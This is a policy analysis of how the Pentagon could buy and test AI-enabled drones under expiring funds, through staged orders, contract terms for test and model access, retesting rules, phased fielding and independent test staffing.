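Suppose an office has $100 million of reconciliation funds for drones that carry an image classifier. It could order all the drones in September, or it could order $30 million worth to test, with an option to buy the rest at a price set in the contract. The other $70 million stays uncommitted until the office uses the option, so the 8.3 percent cut reduces it by $5.81 million.

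If a bad test result would save the whole $70 million, holding back pays once the chance of a bad result exceeds 8.3 percent. But an office that ordered everything could cancel after a bad result and recover some of its money. And if the drones turn out to be good, holding back means that troops get most of them later. Let q be the chance of a bad result, r the share of the $70 million that cancellation would recover, and D the cost of delaying good drones, in millions of dollars. Holding back pays if

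q > (5.81 + D) / (70(1 − r) + D).

| Recovered by canceling | Cost of delay | Break-even chance of a bad result | Break-even if Congress waived the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 8.3% | Any chance |
| 40% | None | 13.8% | Any chance |
| Nothing | $7 million | 16.6% | 9.1% |
| 40% | $7 million | 26.1% | 14.3% |

The office should probably order everything at once if it is buying a familiar drone with a good record. A new classifier could plausibly have a one-in-four chance of a bad result, but nobody has published a figure for how often military AI fails its first serious test, so the office has to estimate the risk. It should ask its testers for that estimate, because the program's supporters have a reason to guess low.

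The test must also be able to find the fault. If the drone is unacceptable because it fails 5 percent of the time, 30 trials have about a 79 percent chance of revealing at least one failure. The simplest break-even then rises from 8.3 percent to about 10.6 percent. If the test runs past a second October and the same cut applies again, the break-even rises to 15.9 percent.

The best evidence for buying in stages comes from the MRAP armored truck, because the Marine Corps enlarged its orders as test results came in. The F-35 shows how expensive it is to find faults late. A contracting officer can buy in stages without new legislation, but each drone costs more because small orders are less efficient and a company may charge to hold its price for later orders.

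The best objection to buying in small steps comes from manufacturers, who will not build a factory when the government has only an option to buy more. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* likewise argues that industry needs steady orders before it will expand. But it also cautions against multiyear contracts for programs that "lack design maturity or proven production ability", and many AI systems fit that description. If an airframe has passed its tests, an office can reasonably promise enough orders to justify a factory, while still buying the classifier in smaller steps.

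### What the law allows

An option commits no money until officials use it. Federal acquisition rules then require available funds, a continuing need and a finding that the option is the best deal available. The plan therefore suits reconciliation funds, which remain legally available through fiscal 2029. With one-year operating money, the whole $70 million would lapse on September 30. The office would then have to pay for the option from the next year's budget, if Congress provided the money, so it would be risking $70 million rather than $5.81 million.

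Another idea is incremental funding, in which the office signs for all the drones but commits the money in installments. Defense rules allow this for research contracts and some services. For production items, the department must normally commit the full price of each item at the start. Congress makes exceptions one program at a time. The House of Representatives, for example, included bill sections that would permit incremental funding for submarine components and for a destroyer. Without an exception, the drone office has to divide its order into fully funded batches.

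The office also can't order drones it won't need for years just to use up this year's money, although it can allow for the time it takes to build them. It can't avoid the cut by signing a contract that takes effect only if the drones pass a test, either. A commitment has to bind the government when officials sign it, and one that depends on a future event generally doesn't count.

### Easing the deadline

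Congress could instead exempt money from the cut while an office holds it for a scheduled test. To qualify, the office would need a test plan with an end date and approval from outside the program, such as from the service's test agency. The exemption would end on the plan's end date, even if the test was unfinished. The idea has a close precedent in the 1985 deficit law, which exempts unspent balances that civilian agencies carry into a new year, but not those in defense.

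If officials had held back all of the nearly $11 billion for AI and uncrewed systems, the exemption would have preserved about $900 million for the department and increased the deficit by the same amount. The evidence for the exemption is mostly the arithmetic in the table, which shows that it roughly halves some of the break-even figures. Officials also held back $3.9 billion in 2026 despite the cut, so some offices see value in waiting. The danger is that the managers of every late program will say they are waiting for a test. Requiring outside approval would limit this but add work for test agencies that are already short of people.

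Limited rollover of unspent money would help offices whose money expires completely. Congress could let a unit keep, say, a tenth of its operating money for AI software for four extra months. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulations, four months of rollover produced 90 percent of the benefit of unlimited rollover, so Congress would not need to give up much control. Rollover greatly reduced the Justice Department's year-end spike in IT spending, but there is little evidence that it improved the quality of that spending, and Britain's spike persisted after a similar reform.

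With rollover, officials who procrastinate might just move the rush from September to January. Lawmakers who distrust the Pentagon's spending plans are also unlikely to loosen their hold on its money, and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that Congress and the Pentagon have disagreed publicly over the past year. Congress might accept a pilot, however. If it let half of a group of similar software offices, chosen by lot, roll over unspent money, auditors could compare the two halves' contracts and test results, which would provide evidence on quality that nobody now has.

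Senate appropriators prefer to rely less on one-time money. Their bill would move nearly $69 billion that the administration requested as one-time spending into regular annual funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. This would make it easier for programs to plan several years of testing, but they would still face a deadline. Annual procurement money also expires, after three years, and an office then loses whatever is left.

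The appropriators also add to the pressure they want to relieve. In their explanatory statement, they complain that officials had obligated "a mere 50 percent" of the reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed. That figure was out of date by November, and the appropriators treat unspent money as a failure without asking why officials held it. An office that waits for a test will look slow by this measure. Congress could ask the Pentagon to report separately how much of its unspent money is waiting for a test. This reporting would cost almost nothing.

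Personnel rules could also help. The House of Representatives would tie appraisals, promotions and bonuses for civilian acquisition staff to a new set of objectives. One is the ability to weigh trade-offs, including whether to stop developing a product with serious technical faults. The objectives leave out the share of the budget that an official spends but include fast delivery, so supervisors could still favor an official who buys quickly over one who makes a sound decision to cancel.

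### Contracts that survive a bad result

A binding order can protect the government if the contract makes acceptance depend on a test. Federal hardware contracts already have a standard way to do this, called first article approval, in which the company builds a few items and the government tests them. If they fail, the company has to correct them or risk losing the contract. Any others it builds before approval are at its own risk. Because the order is binding from the start, the full $100 million counts as obligated and is not subject to the 8.3 percent cut.

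For the drone, the contract could require 150 trials without a wrong label, under listed conditions and with vehicles the company has never seen. Passing this test, which takes 30 days on the range, would support the claim that the failure rate is below about 2 percent. But a drone with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent would have only a 47 percent chance of passing. Allowing one failure in 236 trials would support the same claim and raise that drone's chance to 67 percent, but the test would take 48 days. The two sides should agree on the rule before they sign, because once they have the results, each will want the rule that favors it.

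This clause has long been used for equipment, but no known study has measured how well it works with AI. It also has a serious drawback for the small companies that the Pentagon wants to attract, because a startup may not survive months without payment. A large company will raise its price to cover the risk. The Pentagon could instead pay for each completed stage and hold back perhaps a fifth of the price until the drone passes. For software bought by subscription, a short first term with a right to leave would serve much the same purpose.

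**Protected test money.** If the drone's test range costs a hypothetical $50,000 a day, a 60-day test costs $3 million, or 3 percent of the purchase. The program's leaders could set that sum aside and forbid spending it on more drones without the test agency's consent. They would need to use funds that remain available until the test ends, or pay the range before the funds expire. The House of Representatives proposes requiring the services to submit their developmental testing budgets to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would certify whether each was adequate. Congress would get a list of the inadequate budgets.

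Programs pay for their own operational tests and may cut them when they run short of money. Money for testing therefore needs protection, although no study shows how much this improves testing. The amount should be based on the test plan, because a fixed percentage of a program's budget would give too much to a large order of simple drones and too little to cheap software that ranks targets.

**Data and model access.** Under the House bill, the government would by default receive "government purpose rights" to technical data and software delivered under a contract. It could use this material and share it with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial sale. A company that wanted tighter limits would have to prove its claim with clear and convincing evidence, including records showing that it had paid for the development.

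A default is most useful to a rushed contracting officer because it applies even when nobody has had time to negotiate. But this one has a large gap: it covers only what the company delivers, and its text does not specifically mention training data or model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. If the contract does not order the training data, the government has no copy to hold rights in. The Senate committee's bill would require an "AI functional bill of materials", presumably an inventory of a system's models and other components, from which testers could at least learn what to request.

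Companies object that such rights would expose their most valuable secrets, and some may refuse to sell to the Pentagon. Testing requires access rather than ownership, so much of this conflict is avoidable. A short standard clause could let government testers run each version on hidden test cases, inspect a description of the training data, see the operating logs and get notice before any update. A company could provide some of this access on its own computers. The White House's June memorandum already calls for government approval of material changes by vendors, so notice of updates should be the easiest term to obtain.

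The Pentagon could write this clause once and attach it to every AI purchase. Drafting it would mainly take a few months of lawyers' time. The House bill would also create an ombudsman for intellectual property disputes, with 45 days to gather and review the facts. That is reasonable for most disputes but too slow for an officer with a week left before the end-of-September spending deadline, so the terms have to be ready in advance.

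### Tests that are ready before the system is

A test is cheapest to design before the buying office chooses a supplier. Publishing the test method with the request for bids shows companies what they must prove and discourages those that can't. The office should keep the test images secret, or developers will tune their models to them. If the service has templates, designing a test for a simple system might take only two or three weeks of a tester's time.

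GAO's work on fast-moving companies supports early planning, as does DOT&E's finding that operational tests often reveal faults that earlier tests should have caught. But requirements can change after the contract is awarded. An enemy may adopt new decoys before the test, and the company could refuse to meet a standard that was not in its contract. To allow for this, the contract can fix the number of trials and the pass rule but let the government choose new test conditions within a stated range.

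**Standing teams and ranges** would shorten the wait for testing after the drones arrive. Under the House bill, the Test Resource Management Center would have 180 days to list the U.S. test facilities the department could use, including those at universities and companies. Each entry would describe the equipment and give a contact for booking. The center could also set up regional test hubs, in the United States or abroad, and would have to consider whether the surroundings allow testing against realistic threats and in realistic weather.

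More test capacity would help programs that wait for ships or targets, mostly in the Navy, but not the larger number whose weapons are faulty. The list is cheap, but ranges and crews are expensive, and Congress would be paying for some of them to sit idle between tests. That spare time allows a team to start testing the week a drone arrives.

The Senate committee is more cautious about portable test instruments. It would restrict money for them until the center reports on a common design for instruments used with uncrewed vessels. A common design would let testers compare results between ranges, but the restriction could delay instruments that the Navy needs for the boats it bought in 2026.

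**Retesting by the size of the change** would keep old results useful without repeating every test. A service could start with rules like these for the drone and adjust them with experience:

| Change to the drone | Minimum new testing | Range days |
|---|---|---|
| Security repair, same model | Rerun all stored cases | 0 |
| Retrained model, same task | Stored cases and 30 new live trials | 6 |
| New terrain, sensor or type of target | 150 live trials in the new conditions | 30 |
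| Removal of the operator's approval | 299 live trials and a new senior review | 60 |

The numbers are illustrative. Thirty trials alone support only a weak claim, so the test in the second row is enough only if the new model is much like the old one. A small change in training can have large effects, and developers have an incentive to describe every update as minor, so measured behavior is a better guide than the developer's label. If the new model disagrees with the old one on more than, say, 1 percent of stored cases, the update should move down a row and get the larger test.

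The House of Representatives would similarly require the Pentagon to set standards within 180 days for the officials who run portfolios of uncrewed systems. These would include safety and assurance criteria that several platforms can share, a baseline version of the autonomy software, and a process for testing and deploying updates. Shared criteria would let the Navy reuse some of the evidence from an Air Force test of the same software. The Navy would still need to test the software on a boat, because a successful test on a flying drone does not establish that the software can handle waves.

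The same section would give preference to commercial products that have reached technology readiness level 7 and have worked in a conflict zone. GAO's audits support the first condition, because immature technology slowed many programs meant to move fast. The second condition is less dependable, because a drone that succeeded in one war may fail against a different enemy, and the company that sells it usually controls its performance records.

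### Fielding in steps

A small first batch limits how many faulty systems troops can receive, but an office could still use the whole batch for every kind of mission on the first day. Limits on use would prevent that. After 30 trials without a failure, the drone might at first fly only by day, in open country, with an operator approving each target. The service would allow night missions only after night trials, and attacks without operator approval only after the larger test and senior review.

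The Navy's experience with the Triton surveillance aircraft supports this approach, because the aircraft did useful work despite faults that could prevent certain missions. Congress already applies limits of this kind to other equipment. The House bill would stop trainee pilots from flying the T-7 jet until testing and repairs are complete, and would restrict construction of a new battleship until officials certify that its technology is mature.

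A commander whose base is under attack may ignore a rule against night use, perhaps rightly, so the limits should include an override that the commander can use at once and must report afterwards. The larger problem is that units have to train for rules that change every few months, so a service should lift limits in a few large steps rather than many small ones.

**Waivers that expire.** The fiscal 2026 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress how long it expects a waiver of senior review to last, but it doesn't require the waiver to end then. Congress could limit each waiver to 180 days and allow renewal only with a report on the tests done during the waiver. Officials could still field an urgent weapon immediately. The rule would take a sentence or two of legislation, or the deputy secretary could adopt it by amending the directive.

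The Pentagon has not disclosed any waivers, so there is no public evidence that they have lasted too long. The rule might also lead to routine renewals that nobody reads. It would do more good if each renewal had to state how many trials had been completed since the previous renewal, because a zero would be hard to overlook.

**Incident reporting.** When one crew discovers a fault, the engineers and every other crew should hear about it. The House bill would create a reporting program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and the Senate committee's proposal would create a central record of failures and near misses. The House bill would also require reports twice a year on what the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group fields and how it adapts. These reports cost less than a second accident, but someone has to read them, and secrecy will slow their circulation.

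Reporting a fault does not ensure that it gets fixed. The Army knew about Patriot's identification problems before the 2003 war but left them unsolved. Each serious report should go to a named official who must fix the fault, restrict the system or explain in writing why neither is necessary. Units will also hide mistakes if reporting them leads to punishment. A rule that protects people who report honestly, except in cases of recklessness, would help.

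**A minimum test staff.** All of these safeguards depend on people who do not answer to the program. By the rough calculation from GAO's position counts, DOT&E had about 67 working days of civilian staff time for each program before the 2025 cuts and about 52 in January 2026. Returning to 67 days for each of the 173 programs on the list would take about 58 positions, 13 more than the office had in January. Covering the roughly 95 middle-tier programs that DOT&E does not oversee at the same rate would raise the total to about 90. At an assumed $250,000 a year for each position, the 13 added positions would cost $3.3 million a year and the larger increase about $11 million.

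The House bill would require DOT&E to have a "sufficient" number of deputy directors, all from the Senior Executive Service. That would restore their rank and conflict with the 2025 order, which allowed the office only one such executive. But the bill sets no number, so a defense secretary could decide that two deputies are enough. Congress could instead set a minimum for the whole office. A minimum per program would be worse, because the Pentagon could meet it by shortening the list of programs the office oversees.

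Critics of DOT&E will object that more staff means more demands for tests, which the services have sometimes found excessive. They have a point, since GAO's 2015 review found a few expensive disputes. A reasonable compromise would give DOT&E more staff but require it to respond to a test plan within perhaps 30 days. Hiring people who understand machine learning also takes time, so it would have to begin in 2027 to help with the drones that the Pentagon bought in 2026.

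### Which to adopt first

The ranking below is based on judgment and gives the most weight to safeguards that have some evidence behind them and that officials could start using before the next September rush.

| Rank | Safeguard | Evidence | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small first batch with an option on the rest | Good for hardware, indirect for AI | Legal now, for money that lasts |
| 2 | Tests and model access agreed before award | Moderate | Needs standard terms, not a new law |
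| 3 | Minimum independent test staff | Moderate | Cheap, but hiring is slow |
| 4 | Incident reporting with a duty to respond | Moderate, from cases | Reporting programs in both bills |
| 5 | Acceptance tied to tests | Long practice, little study | Legal now, hard on small firms |
| 6 | Limits on use that lift with evidence | A few cases | Services could adopt them |
| 7 | Standing test teams and ranges | Moderate, strongest for the Navy | Expensive and slow to build |
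| 8 | Retesting scaled to each update | Sound reasoning, no field trial | Needs automation and stored cases |
| 9 | Protected test money | Weak | Services could adopt it |
| 10 | Waivers that expire | No public cases to judge by | Short change to law or policy |
| 11 | Exemption from the cut during tests | Arithmetic only | Needs an act of Congress |
| 12 | Limited rollover | Good on timing, weak on quality | Needs an act of Congress |

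Rollover comes last even though it has the best economic research behind it, because that research is mostly about when agencies spend, not whether they buy better systems. Rollover also doesn't ease the pressure of a fielding date. The first four safeguards help under either pressure, since a drone office hurried by a commander needs a small first batch and access to the model as much as one whose funds are about to expire.

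Some of the safeguards also work poorly alone. A contract option is of little use if the test that should decide whether to exercise it has no range, no staff or no access to the model. An office that can do only one thing before September 30 should therefore put the terms for testing and model access into the contract. It can still add range days and testers the following spring, but a company that already has its order has little reason to open its model to inspection.
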